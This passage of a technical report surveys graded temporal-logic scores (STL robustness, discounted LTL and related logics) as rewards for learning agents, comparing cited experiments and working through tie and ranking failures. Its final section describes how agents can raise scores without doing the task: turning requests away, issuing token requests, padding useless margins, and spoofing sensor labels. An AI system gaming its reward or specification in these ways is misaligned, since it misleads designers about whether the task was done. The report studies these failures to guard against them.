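A conjunction whose parts score 0.2 and 1 gets 0.55, while one whose parts both score 0.2 gets 0.2. The traditional minimum gives 0.2 to both. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the idea to continuous time and preserves soundness.

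The next table shows the three scores for the run above and three variations (my own arithmetic). For the last column, I assumed that distances range from 0 to 10 m.

| Run | Traditional (m) | Smoothed, β = 10 (m) | Arithmetic-geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run above | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.070 |
| Same, but 0.8 m from the obstacle at every step | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.022 |
| Same, but 0.4 m from the obstacle at step 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.001 |
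| 1.1 m from the goal and 2 m from the obstacle at every step | −0.10 | 0.08 | −0.005 |

Both repairs separate the first two runs, which tie under the traditional score. The arithmetic-geometric mean also gets every sign right, so it ranks every satisfying run above every violating one. But it barely penalises a brief violation, because it divides one bad step by the length of the run. An agent that maximises its average score would choose a coin flip between the first and third runs, which averages 0.034, over the second run for certain, which scores 0.022. It would therefore accept a 50% chance of breaking the rule for a wider margin in the other half of its runs. Under the traditional score it would choose the second run, which scores 0.30 against the coin flip's average of 0.10.

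Averaging also changes what "eventually" means. The order of the steps has no effect on the average, so two early steps in the region score the same as two late ones at the same depth. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret their version as satisfying the requirement as early and for as long as possible, but arriving early helps only because it leaves more time to stay, and staying is pointless for a robot that has to press a button once.

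Their experiments optimise trajectories directly, without a learning agent. In one, a robot has to visit one region during steps 1 to 5 and another during steps 6 to 10. The plan with the highest smoothed score reaches the centre of each region for a single step, while the plan based on the arithmetic-geometric mean stays for two steps in the first region and three in the second. They then simulated both plans 100 times with random noise added to the control inputs. The first plan failed in 58% of the runs and the second in 41%, which is still a high failure rate, and both plans were fixed sequences of inputs that could not react to the noise.

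### Agents trained on robustness

A learning agent needs rewards during a run, but the robustness of a run is known only at the end. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore uses an interval that is certain to contain the final robustness. After step 2 of the run above, the final robustness cannot exceed 0.3, whatever the robot does next.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner instead compute the score of the run so far at every step and use the change in score as the agent's reward. Their specifications are temporal behaviour trees, whose leaves are STL formulas and whose other nodes combine them in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or by repetition. Two extra terms address the problems with the minimum. One penalises each step the agent spends violating a safety rule, so the reward still responds after the first violation. The other rewards progress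 on every branch of a parallel node, including those that do not currently determine the score. The method also derives a curriculum from the tree, so the agent learns the leaves before the combinations.

They tested it on six tasks, four on small grids and two in a continuous plane with waypoints and circular hazards. Each method trained for 2 million steps with 20 random seeds, and the satisfaction rate is the share of 100 test episodes per seed that met the specification. Every method solved the simplest grid task, reaching one target. The other five tasks separated them:

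| Reward | Grid: two targets in order | Grid: patrol | Grid: reach and avoid | Plane: reach | Plane: reach and avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness with curriculum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Robustness alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward from an automaton | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 1 for completing the task | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The second and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison of a graded reward with a Boolean one, since neither uses a curriculum. Robustness scores much higher on four of the five tasks, and both score 0 on the last. The study also tested a Boolean reward with a curriculum, which reached only 0.50 and 0.60 on the first two tasks in the table and 0 on the others.

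Robustness alone never solved the continuous task with hazards. The paper attributes this to a conflict between reaching the goal and avoiding the hazards, which the curriculum removes by teaching the agent to reach the goal first. The gap between 0.85 and 0.74 on the grid is less convincing, because the reported uncertainties are 0.06 and 0.08. Both domains are also very small, and the extra reward terms add parameters to tune.

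Krsmanović and Finkbeiner also relate a policy's average score to its probability of satisfying the specification. If we ignore their safety penalty and discounting, violating runs score at most 0 and satisfying runs score at most some maximum M, so a policy with average score E satisfies the specification with probability at least E/M. If the environment is deterministic and every starting state allows a positive score, a policy that maximises the average score always satisfies the specification.

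This second guarantee fails when outcomes are random, so robustness passes the ranking test for runs but not for policies. A policy that satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.6 in 90% of runs and violates it by 0.1 in the rest has an average robustness of 0.53. It therefore scores higher than a policy that satisfies the formula in every run with a margin of 0.3 (own arithmetic). The bound is still correct, since it guarantees at least 88% satisfaction when M is 0.6, but an agent trained on average robustness would give up certain satisfaction for the higher average.

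### Experiments from 2016

Aksaray and colleagues compared an agent trained to maximise the satisfaction probability with one trained to maximise the expected robustness. Both used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, on small grids where a chosen move succeeds with probability 0.93. Each agent's state included its last few positions, because the truth of a nested formula depends on them.

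| Task | Objective | Satisfaction rate | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 7 steps | Satisfaction probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| | Expected robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Keep revisiting two regions every 2 steps | Satisfaction probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| | Expected robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

On the second task, the agent trained on robustness satisfied the formula more often than the agent trained on satisfaction. An agent that fully optimised satisfaction could not do worse on this measure, so the difference must come from learning. The paper's explanation is that robustness gives "partial credit" for runs that almost succeed, while under the Boolean objective the agent searches at random until it first succeeds.

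The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The learning rate was 0.95^k in episode k, so it fell below 0.00004 by episode 200 of 2,000 (own arithmetic). The convergence theorem the paper cites requires the learning rates to sum to infinity, but these sum to 19. The agents learned nearly everything in the first hundred or so episodes, which favours the reward that agents learn from fastest.

For an "eventually" task, the method gives a reward of e^(βr) at every step, where r is the margin at that step and β = 50. The proof that this leads to nearly optimal policies assumes that maximising the average of a quantity also maximises the average of its logarithm, which is false when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy's best margin is always 1, while another's is 1.1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average robustness, 1 against 0.55, but the second earns about 74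 times the reward on average if only the best step of each run is counted (own arithmetic). The reward therefore encourages risk-taking on "eventually" tasks that expected robustness would not.

Li and colleagues proposed temporal logic as an answer to reward hacking. Their example, from the AI safety literature, is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up and learns to make messes so that it can clean them up. They argue that a formula with a robustness score is harder to misinterpret than a hand-made sum of bonuses and penalties. The argument works for this example because a score for "eventually clean, and clean from then on" takes one value for the whole run, so making a mess and removing it earns nothing extra. A robustness score does not help when the formula omits something the designer wanted.

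Their logic, truncated LTL, evaluates formulas on finite runs of any length and makes time windows optional. They object that with STL, the designer of a robot that puts a beer in the fridge would have to set a time limit for every movement, and a badly chosen limit could make the task impossible for the hardware. Truncated LTL also has a "then" operator, where φ T ψ requires φ to hold at least once before ψ does.

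In simulation, a three-jointed arm had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles, and then, in a harder task, visit three goals in a fixed order. Over four random seeds per condition, the robustness reward did about as well as a carefully tuned distance-based reward on the first task and much better on the second. With a reward made up only of fixed bonuses and penalties, the arm learned nothing useful on the second task. However, all the policies were scored by robustness, which only one of them had been trained on.

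The physical experiment had a more independent measure, which was whether a Baxter robot could place a slice of bread in a toaster. The robot had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open it there. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 trials. The one trained on a hand-written reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. The robustness formula printed in the paper takes the maximum of the margins for avoiding the table and the toaster, but the logic's rules require the minimum. Taken literally, the formula would allow the gripper to hit the toaster as long as it stayed off the table. This is probably a misprint, since according to the paper, entering the toaster region reduced the agent's reward during training.

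### Task success and gaming

None of these studies measures gaming. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, like Aksaray and colleagues, count a run as successful if it satisfies the formula, and Li and colleagues mostly compare robustness scores. A policy that satisfied the formula in a way the designer never intended would count as a success by all of these measures. Detecting it would require separately judging, without the formula, whether the agent did what the designer wanted. The ten toaster trials come closest, although a single hand-written reward is a weak comparison.

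Aksaray and colleagues found that, even on the simplest task, agents trained on robustness tended to head for the deepest point of the target region, although the formula only required them to enter it. This nearly tripled the average margin, but the satisfaction rate could rise only from 0.999 to 1.000.

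## Remaining ties and wrong rankings

Discounted LTL correctly breaks the tie between PROMPT and LATE, but other ties remain for four reasons. Some of the new scores also rank a violating trace above a satisfying one.

### What the formula leaves out

Two traces that agree on every proposition in a formula get the same score in all of these logics, because an atom depends only on its own proposition and every operator depends only on the values of its subformulas. If two robots reach their charger at step 5 and one of them knocks over a lamp on the way, both score 0.59 under F_0.9 charged. No choice of discount factor, weight or window would give them different scores.

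Robustness has the same limit, but for signals instead of propositions. If no predicate measures the distance to the lamp, hitting it gives the same margin as missing it by a metre. The designer can add G ¬lamp_broken, but only after anticipating that the lamp might get broken.

### One bad step sets the score

Once the scheduler with the grant formula has given one short grant, it can shorten all the others as much without lowering its score, and the same holds for slow grants. Under G(req → F_0.9 grant), with an ordinary G, a server that takes 20 steps over every request scores 0.12, the same as one that takes 20 steps over the first request and one step over each of the others. Almagor and colleagues acknowledge this "worst case" nature of the logic and argue that it suits their disk example, where a single repair that stops too early causes many errors. It suits a server less well, because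 each customer cares about their own wait.

Strict discounting constrains the slow server even less. A request at step 21 that never gets a grant has a discounted value of 0.89, far above 0.12, so the server can ignore every request that arrives after its first grant and still score 0.12. The 2023 version of geometric LTL does better because it penalises each lapse separately. A dropped request at step 25 lowers the slow server's score from 0.122 to 0.113, a small penalty but enough to break the tie (own arithmetic).

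*Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) gives an example in which a strictly worse trace gets the same robustness as a better one under the min-and-max rules. Falsification is the search, guided by the robustness score, for inputs that make a system violate its specification. The paper's alternative scores a conjunction of two satisfied parts, with margins x and y, as 1/(1/x + 1/y), which is always below the smaller of the two. If "always" applies this rule across steps, the obstacle margins of the worked run from the robustness section give 0.13, and a robot that stays 0.8 m from the obstacle throughout gets 0.05 (own arithmetic). The minimum is 0.3 for both. The alternative is not always better, since the paper also shows a trace that only the minimum ranks as one would hope.

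Others have turned the complaint into a formal requirement. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) calls it shadow-lifting. If all M parts of a conjunction have the same nonzero score, a small improvement in any one part should raise the total. In the paper's own metric, the total rises by 1/M of the improvement. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) sets a stronger requirement, that an improvement in any part should always raise the total. The arithmetic-geometric mean fails this, since parts of −0.1 and 0.2 give −0.05, and so do parts of −0.1 and 0.9 (own arithmetic). The smoothed minimum meets the stronger requirement but loses soundness. The paper proposes an exponential version, which it describes as the first known to have both properties.

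Even so, ties remain at the threshold. Any continuous score that is positive when every part is positive and negative when any part is negative must be 0 whenever the worst part is exactly 0, however good the other parts are (own derivation).

### Too few values

The grant formula G(req → (grant ⊕_3/4 X grant)) has four possible values, so at least two of any five traces tie. More values would do little to distinguish delays, because of the operators F, G, U and X, only X can count how often the same step repeats. On traces with a request at step 0, a single grant at step n and nothing in between, an LTL[F] formula with at most k nested X operators has the same value for every n above k + 1, whatever its weights (own derivation). With one X, waits of 3 and 3,000 steps tie, and even with 20 nested X operators, all waits of 22 steps or more tie.

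### Differences too small to matter

Discounting gives each delay a different value, but the values for long delays are nearly equal. At λ = 0.9, the values of two traces that agree for the first 44 steps differ by at most 0.01. Under F_0.9 p, reaching p at step 60 scores 0.002 and never reaching it scores 0. Under G_0.9 q, a failure at step 60 scores 0.998 and no failure scores 1.

A perfect optimiser would still detect a score difference of 0.002, but a learner has to estimate scores from samples. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, it needs about 180,000 runs of each policy before that difference amounts to two standard errors. A small risk of immediate failure can also lower the score more than certain failure later. A policy that is certain to fail at step 60 scores 0.998, while one that fails at once in 1% of runs and otherwise stays safe forever scores 0.99,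 so the agent chooses the policy that is certain to fail (own arithmetic).

A slower discounting function only moves the boundary later. For example, 1/(i + 1) falls to 0.01 at step 99. Cutting the trace off at a fixed length is even cruder. Alur and colleagues point out that on finite traces, GF p ("p infinitely often") and FG p ("p from some point on") both mean that p holds at the last step.

### Violations that outscore satisfactions

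As shown in the comparison with geometric LTL, F_λ p ∧ G_λ q at λ = 0.9 gives the violating trace FAST-UNSAFE a higher score (0.59) than the satisfying trace SLOW-SAFE (0.12). When both operators are discounted, satisfying traces can score anything down to 0 and violating traces anything up to 1.

SLOW-SAFE could give up on safety almost immediately without lowering its score. The score is 0.12 because p comes at step 20. If q failed for good at step 2, the value of G_0.9 q would be 0.19, and the minimum would still be 0.12 (own arithmetic). According to Alur and colleagues, when this formula's two goals compete, the optimal policy is to try to stay where q holds for the first log_λ 0.5 steps (7 at λ = 0.9), then head for p as fast as possible.

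The request formula has the same defect. Under G_λ(req → F_λ grant), PROMPT scores 0.90 and LATE-DROPPED scores 0.96. Making the first request wait one step lowers the score by 1 − λ, or 0.1, while dropping a request at step i lowers it by λ^i. From step 22 onwards, dropping a request therefore lowers the score less than making the first request wait one step (own arithmetic).

A formula that no trace can satisfy can also score well above zero. The contradictory G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, from Alur and colleagues, reaches 0.478 at λ = 0.9 and 0.4998 at λ = 0.99. This is harmless on its own, since there is no satisfying trace to outrank, but it can cause a wrong ranking in a disjunction such as (G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p) ∨ F_λ goal. In Boolean LTL the first half is always false, so the formula means F goal. At λ = 0.9, an agent that keeps p for 7 steps, drops it and never reaches the goal scores 0.48, while an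 agent that keeps p throughout and reaches the goal at step 10 scores 0.35 (own arithmetic). Formulas that are equivalent in LTL can therefore rank behaviours differently once discounted, so simplifying a formula before training, by hand or with a tool, can change which behaviour scores higher.

Leaving G undiscounted fixes much of this. Under F_0.9 p ∧ G q, FAST-UNSAFE scores 0 and SLOW-SAFE still scores 0.12. More generally, if the designer discounts only "eventually" and "until" operators that are not under a negation, and leaves everything else as in LTL, discounting can only lower a value, so every trace that violates the undiscounted formula still scores 0 (own derivation). A satisfying trace can also score 0. If the first request waits one step for its grant, the second two, the third three and so on, every request is granted, but the values λ, λ², λ³, … approach 0, and G takes their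 infimum, which is 0.

The discounted safe-arrival value in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is of this safer kind. A run that reaches a target set at step τ without failing first gets β^τ, where β is the discount factor, and every other run gets 0. This ranks single runs correctly, at least for a task that ends on arrival. A designer who also cares about what happens afterwards needs the undiscounted G, and gives up the learning guarantee that strict discounting provides.

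Almagor and colleagues also allow a discount towards a value other than 0, for example towards 1/2 to express ambivalence about the future. If an event i steps away counts for λ^i times its own value plus (1 − λ^i)/2, then SLOW-SAFE scores 0.50 and FAST-UNSAFE 0.33, which is the right order. But a trace that keeps q forever and never reaches p also scores 0.50 (own arithmetic), so an agent that stays where it is does as well as SLOW-SAFE.

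### Weighted averages

Weighted averages can rank an unsafe trace above a safe one even when G is undiscounted. For example, G safe ⊕_0.3 F_0.9 goal gives safety a weight of 0.3 and a discounted goal a weight of 0.7. An unsafe trace that reaches the goal at step 1 scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while a safe trace that reaches it at step 20 scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.39 (own arithmetic).

A weight of at least one half on safety corrects the order of single traces, because a safe trace that reaches the goal then scores more than the safety weight and no violating trace does. The problem returns when outcomes are random. With equal weights, a policy that always reaches the goal at step 1 but is safe in only 60% of runs averages 0.75, while one that is always safe and arrives at step 20 gets 0.56. Even at a weight of 0.99, the agent accepts up to about a 0.8% risk of an unsafe run to arrive at step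 1 instead of step 20 (own arithmetic). Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what "unsafe" means, but someone who chooses 0.99 probably intends to rule out unsafe runs entirely.

### Letting λ approach 1

For a single F or G, the problem with λ = 0.9 is that it discounts the future too steeply. F_λ p is positive exactly when p occurs, and G_λ p is 1 exactly when p never fails, so each ranks traces correctly at any λ. As λ approaches 1, their values approach the Boolean verdicts, and the average over a policy's runs approaches its satisfaction probability.

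How close λ has to be to 1 depends on the environment. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a coin flip and a sure route through a waiting state, which it leaves with probability ε per step. It prefers the sure route only if λ is above 1/(1 + ε) (own derivation), which is about 0.999 for ε = 0.001. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves a result of the same type for rewards built from an automaton. Under an assumption, there are a bound on the rewards and a discount factor for which the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues object that earlier reductions of this sort need parameters that depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

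For a conjunction, raising λ far enough corrects the ranking of any given pair of traces, as it does for SLOW-SAFE and FAST-UNSAFE. But at every λ some pair is ranked wrongly, and the agent chooses its behaviour after the designer has chosen λ. At λ = 0.99, for example, a trace where p holds at step 5 and q fails at step 100 scores 0.63, while one where p holds at step 50 and q never fails scores 0.61 (own arithmetic). In the contradictory formula, the score of any fixed trace tends to 0 as λ approaches 1, but the best score available at each λ tends to 1/2.

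Nested operators are worse, because the value of a single satisfying trace may never approach 1. Let p hold at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. This trace satisfies GF p. The value of G_λ F_λ p is 1 minus the largest penalty λ^i (1 − λ^d), where d is the wait from step i to the next p. After p holds at step N, the next wait starts at step N + 1 and lasts N − 1 steps, so its penalty is

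λ^(N+1) − λ^(2N) = λx − x², with x = λ^N.

This penalty is never more than λ²/4, so the value stays above 0.75 (for λ above 0.75, where the one-step wait at the start does not matter). But x takes the values λ, λ², λ⁴, λ⁸ and so on, squaring each time. When λ is close to 1, one of these values always lies between 0.382 and 0.618, because 0.618² = 0.382. At that x, the penalty is at least about 0.236, so the value is at most about 0.764. The value is 0.80 at λ = 0.9, 0.756 at 0.99, 0.760 at 0.999 and 0.754 at 0.9999 (own derivation). A larger λ gives more weight to distant steps, where this trace has longer gaps.

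For GF p alone, this does little damage to the ranking, since any particular violating trace sinks to 0 and eventually falls below 0.75. In a larger formula, the order may never settle. Take F_λ G_λ a ∨ G_λ F_λ b and two traces:

- In the satisfying trace, b holds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a never holds.
- In the violating trace, b never holds, and a holds except at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last.

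At λ = 1 − 1/4096, the violating trace gets 0.94 and the satisfying one 0.76, because the violating trace has a long stretch of a between steps 256 and 65,536. At a λ still closer to 1, the next stretch gives the violating trace 0.996. The order is right again in between, but it keeps reversing as λ approaches 1, so no λ is close enough to 1 to guarantee the right order from there on (own derivation).

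These traces need gaps that grow without limit in a regular pattern. An agent with finite memory in a finite MDP produces such a trace with probability 0, so the example matters mainly for environments that change over time, such as a service whose customers gradually leave.

Giving the inner operator a discount factor much closer to 1 than the outer one fixes this problem. For the doubling trace, G_0.99 F_0.9999 p has the value 0.997. With the factors swapped, G_0.9999 F_0.99 p has the value 0.06 (own arithmetic). In general, if the inner factors go to 1 first and the outer ones afterwards, the value of every formula tends to its Boolean verdict on every trace. This works because, while the outer factor stays fixed, only finitely many steps matter much, and the inner values converge over those steps (own derivation).

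Game theory has similar results. *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) studies games where players move simultaneously, and uses a limit value obtained by sending several discount parameters to their limits one after another. In *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2010) study a family that includes parity games, to which researchers commonly reduce LTL tasks. They prove that the games in this family are limits of discounted games, and that both values and optimal strategies carry over to the limit.

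This fix makes learning harder. An inner discount factor of 0.9999 has a horizon of about 46,000 steps at a tolerance of 0.01, and formulas with several discount factors are the ones that may need infinite memory.

### Averages over runs

Robustness avoids all of these inversions on single runs, but its average over runs can still favour a policy that fails more often. Margins have no upper limit, so a big enough success can outweigh any amount of failure. For example, one policy might fail nine runs in ten by a margin of 1, while another always succeeds with a margin of 0.2. The first has the higher average if its margin in the tenth run is above 11 (own arithmetic).

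In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) argue that, for some "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. They assume that each state either always or never satisfies the inner requirement, that margins are bounded, and that states deeper inside the satisfying region tend to have larger margins.

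The proof seems to have a gap. It shows that average robustness rises with the satisfaction probability if the typical margins of satisfying and violating runs stay the same, but a policy can change those margins too. Suppose one route always reaches a thin target region with a margin of 0.2, and another reaches the centre of a wide one with a margin of 5 but gets stuck outside in 10% of runs, with a margin of −1. This setup appears to meet all three assumptions, and the second route has the higher average robustness, 4.4 against 0.2, but the lower satisfaction probability (own derivation).

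Their experiments still favour robustness. On a simple reaching task, policies trained on either objective satisfied the formula in every test run. On a task of visiting two regions every four time units, the policy trained on satisfaction probability never satisfied the formula after 1,200 episodes, while the one trained on robustness always did. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the limited training and to the same partial credit that Aksaray and colleagues describe. They also note that if no policy can satisfy the formula, all policies tie at probability 0, while robustness still favours the ones that come closest. So robustness can work better as a learning signal even when it describes the designer's goal less accurately.

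Setting a minimum margin keeps some of the grading. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures robustness as a margin in time and maximises the probability that this margin is at least δ. For the two routes above, a δ of 0.1 favours the one that never fails, with probability 1 against 0.9, while a δ of 1 favours the other, with probability 0.9 against 0. All runs that meet the threshold still tie, as in Boolean LTL with a stricter requirement.

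The conflict between breaking ties and ranking policies also arises in graded logics that don't use robustness. Suppose a logic gives two satisfying traces different scores, a < b, and some violating trace a score c below a. A policy that gets c in a small enough share of runs and b in the rest has a higher average score than a policy that always gets a, although only the second always satisfies the formula (own derivation). Average scores can therefore rank policies by satisfaction probability in every environment only if all satisfying traces tie.

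The table therefore applies the ranking test only to single traces. It leaves out ties between traces that agree on the formula's propositions or signals, because they occur in every logic.

| Logic | PROMPT and LATE | Other ties that remain | Every satisfying trace above every violating one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean LTL | tie at 1 | all satisfying traces, and all violating ones | yes |
| Discounted LTL, every operator discounted | 0.90 and 0.12 | lapses milder than the worst one; near-ties beyond the horizon | no: LATE-DROPPED 0.96, PROMPT 0.90 |
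| Discounted LTL, only F and U discounted, not under negation | 0.90 and 0.12 | waits no longer than the worst one | never reversed, but a tie at 0 if waits grow without limit |
| Geometric LTL, 2023 version | 0.90 and 0.12 | near-ties beyond the horizon | no: LATE-DROPPED 0.96, PROMPT 0.90 |
| LTL[F] | tie at 1/2 in the formula that penalises an absence of requests | all traces with the same one of finitely many values | depends on the weights |
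| Robust LTL | tie at 1111 | all traces with the same one of five values | yes without implications; no for G p → G q |
| Robustness | tie, since the propositions have no margins | everything except the worst part of the run | yes, apart from scores of exactly 0 |

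## Ways to raise the score without doing the task better

Most of the behaviours compared so far attempt the task. An agent may also raise its score by changing what the formula applies to. It can prevent a condition from arising, satisfy a test with a token event, build up an unnecessary margin, or make a proposition true when the fact it is meant to represent is false.

### Avoiding the trigger

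IDLE and PROMPT score the same under Boolean LTL, but IDLE scores higher under discounting. Under G_λ(req → F_λ grant) at λ = 0.9, IDLE scores 1 and PROMPT scores 0.90, so a server that can turn requests away can raise its score by doing so. IDLE also scores higher under the 2023 version of geometric LTL and under the grant formula.

A step without a request already has the highest possible value, so another request can lower the score but never raise it. Under Boolean LTL, blocking new requests only helps a server that sometimes fails to grant one, but with discounting it also helps a server that grants every request but takes one step to do so.

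The strength of the incentive depends on how the logic combines the parts of a formula. On the FrozenLake grid that Bacchiani used, only one of the two eight-move paths crosses the act square and so has to visit reset. At λ = 0.9, discounted LTL gives "eventually goal" a value of 0.43 on both paths. The reset clause scores higher on both, because the reset comes less than eight steps after act. Discounted LTL takes the minimum of the two values, so the paths tie at 0.43. Geometric LTL multiplies the values. If the agent reached act at step 2 and reset at step 5, the reset clause would score 0.78 and the whole formula 0.34, compared with 0.43 for the path that avoids act (own arithmetic).

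Robustness can strongly reward avoidance, because an untriggered condition is scored by its distance from the trigger. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) measured this on a physical robot arm that has to push a bowl of fake fruit across a table. They wanted the arm not to touch the table while pushing, so they required the arm's tip to be above a height of 0.25 whenever a contact sensor reads above 100. The sensor reads about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it. A run in which the arm never touches the bowl therefore scores about 80, while runs with contact score about 0, because the height margin alone then sets the score.

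Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested six policies, one of which missed the bowl in most of its runs. Ranking the policies by average robustness on this formula would put that policy first (own derivation). They don't rank the policies this way, but use the score as one of several measures and interpret the two clusters as showing which runs made contact. The policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, so none was trained to raise the score.

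The designer can easily fix this case by adding "eventually the bowl is in the target area", which can't be satisfied without contact. A run that never moves the bowl then gets a negative score. A server has no such requirement, since it can satisfy the request formula without ever receiving a request.

If the agent cannot influence the trigger, it cannot raise its score by avoiding it. Almagor and Kupferman treat requests as input signals, which the environment sets. Where the agent does have some influence, a designer could borrow their method for assumptions about the environment and average the score only over runs with at least one request. This excludes empty runs, but the agent could still choose which runs are empty. Suppose the connection is good in half of the runs, where the server can grant 99% of requests, and bad in the other half, where it can grant 60%. A server that accepts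 every request averages 0.795 under the Boolean formula, while one that closes its intake whenever the connection is bad averages 0.99 (own arithmetic).

Bacchiani advises inspecting the trained policy. For each clause, his audit measures how often the policy's successful runs would still satisfy the formula if the clause's outcome were impossible. It also computes the lowest value of this measure that any sufficiently successful policy could reach, which shows whether the clause goes unused because of the environment or because of what the agent learned. On FrozenLake the lowest value is 0, so the agents that avoided act had an equally good alternative. If two policies perform equally well, he recommends the one that exercises the clause. He also recommends tests that force the trigger to occur. These tests are probably the most direct remedy, because they don't require choosing another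 number correctly.

### Passing a vacuity test with a token request

The formula that caps the score of a run without requests at 1/4 penalizes avoiding requests. But a server that can issue requests can lift the cap for the whole run by issuing one pointless request.

The table applies this to the earlier server, which receives one request per run and can grant it in 90% of runs. Each grant lasts two steps. In the last column, the designer has replaced req in the cap with a proposition that is true only for requests from users. The figures are my own calculations.

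| Policy | Boolean formula | Formula with the cap | Cap counts only users' requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Close the intake | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Close the intake, then issue and grant one request | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Counting only users' requests prevents the server from raising its score with a token request, at least if it can't impersonate a user. But the server can still grant one real user's request and then close. Suppose a thousand users send requests in each run, and the server succeeds in granting each request with probability 0.999. If it stays open, it grants all of them in only 37% of runs, and a single failure makes the score 0. If it closes after serving the first user, it scores 1 in 99.9% of runs (own arithmetic).

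The designer could replace G ¬user_req with F G ¬user_req, so that the cap applies whenever requests eventually stop. The server then has to keep accepting requests forever to avoid the cap, but one a year is enough. The designer can limit the gaps between requests with a discounted operator, such as G F_0.99 user_req, but the discount factor has to match how often users really send requests. The score also then depends partly on demand, so even a server that accepts every request scores lower on a quiet night.

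### Margins with no value to the user

The robustness score rises whenever the worst margin grows, even if the larger margin helps no one. Suppose a delivery robot has 60 seconds to come within 1 m of a door while staying more than 0.5 m from obstacles. One route takes 20 seconds and passes 0.8 m from a shelf, and another takes 55 seconds and stays at least 2 m from every obstacle. If the robot stops right at the door either way, the short route scores 0.3 and the long one scores 1 (own arithmetic). The higher-scoring route makes the customer wait 35 seconds longer for clearance that may serve no purpose.

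Both routes complete the task, so this is milder than turning customers away. It can also be what the designer wants, if the robot's position is uncertain or the shelf might move, but the formula doesn't specify whether that is the case.

Repairing the ties in the traditional score can make this problem worse. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) compares three controllers on the task of keeping a robot in a circular region. The robot starts close to the edge, which limits the score of every plan under traditional robustness, so the controller cannot distinguish plans that stay near the middle from plans that don't, and the robot drifts away from the centre. With the arithmetic-geometric mean, or with the paper's own measure, the robot stays near the centre. The paper counts this as an improvement, and it is one for the paper's purposes, but the averaged score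 rewards holding the centre at every step, even when any position in the region would do. The robot's trajectories were also longer with the arithmetic-geometric mean than with the paper's measure.

A designer who knows how much margin is useful can cap it. In STL, the designer can add a conjunct whose margin is always, say, 0.2, so that the minimum never exceeds 0.2. The sign of the score stays correct, and the two delivery routes now tie at 0.2, so the designer can add a separate preference for the shorter one.

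A cap also limits the gain from the gambles described earlier. With margins capped at 0.2, a policy with a margin of 0.6 in 90% of runs and −0.1 in the rest averages 0.17, while one with a constant margin of 0.3 averages 0.2. Any policy that always keeps at least the capped margin has the highest possible average. If no policy can do that, the gamble may still score higher than a steady policy, such as one with a constant margin of 0.05 (own arithmetic).

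Discounting does the same with time, because each step saved raises the score even if the user would never notice it.

### True labels for false facts

Formulas refer to the world only through labels. In theory, the labelling function is part of the model and correct by definition, but in a real system it is a sensor with a threshold or a trained classifier. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction. A formula can state precisely what the car should do, but the car has to determine whether "a pedestrian is crossing" is true from cameras and laser scanners with noisy or blocked views.

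If an agent can make a label true when the underlying fact is false, every logic in this report gives the false trace the same score as a genuine trace with the same labels. Grading can also turn a tie into a preference for the false trace. Under Boolean LTL, a robot that reaches its charger at step 20 ties with one that trips the "charged" sensor at step 1, but under F_0.9 charged they score 0.12 and 0.90. With robustness, a false reading can directly determine the margin. If the robot covers its range sensor and the sensor then reports 10 m, the obstacle margin is 9.5 m (own arithmetic).

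*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) gives an exact condition for when a specification can separate doing a task from not doing it. The paper defines a task as a set of complete traces, which record every state, action and observation. A specification usually refers to only part of this record, such as the observations. The task is well-posed for that part if no trace inside the task looks the same as a trace outside it. In the paper's example, a robot has to keep returning to a goal region, and its detector fires exactly when it is there, so the observations are enough to specify the task. If the detector also fired at one other spot, a robot that kept returning to that spot could produce the same observations as one that did the task. Any formula over the observations, graded or not, would then give both robots the same score.

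Label errors can also come from misperception. In the Gold Mining Problem of Li, Chen and colleagues, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. At one pyrite cell, it assigns probability 0.6 to finding gold. If it treats anything above 50% as true, it digs there and assumes that it has gold. If it instead updates a probability after each dig as though digs at that cell were independent, its confidence that it has gold rises from 0.6 after the first dig to 0.84 after the second and 0.94 after the third (own arithmetic), although the repeated digs give no new evidence.

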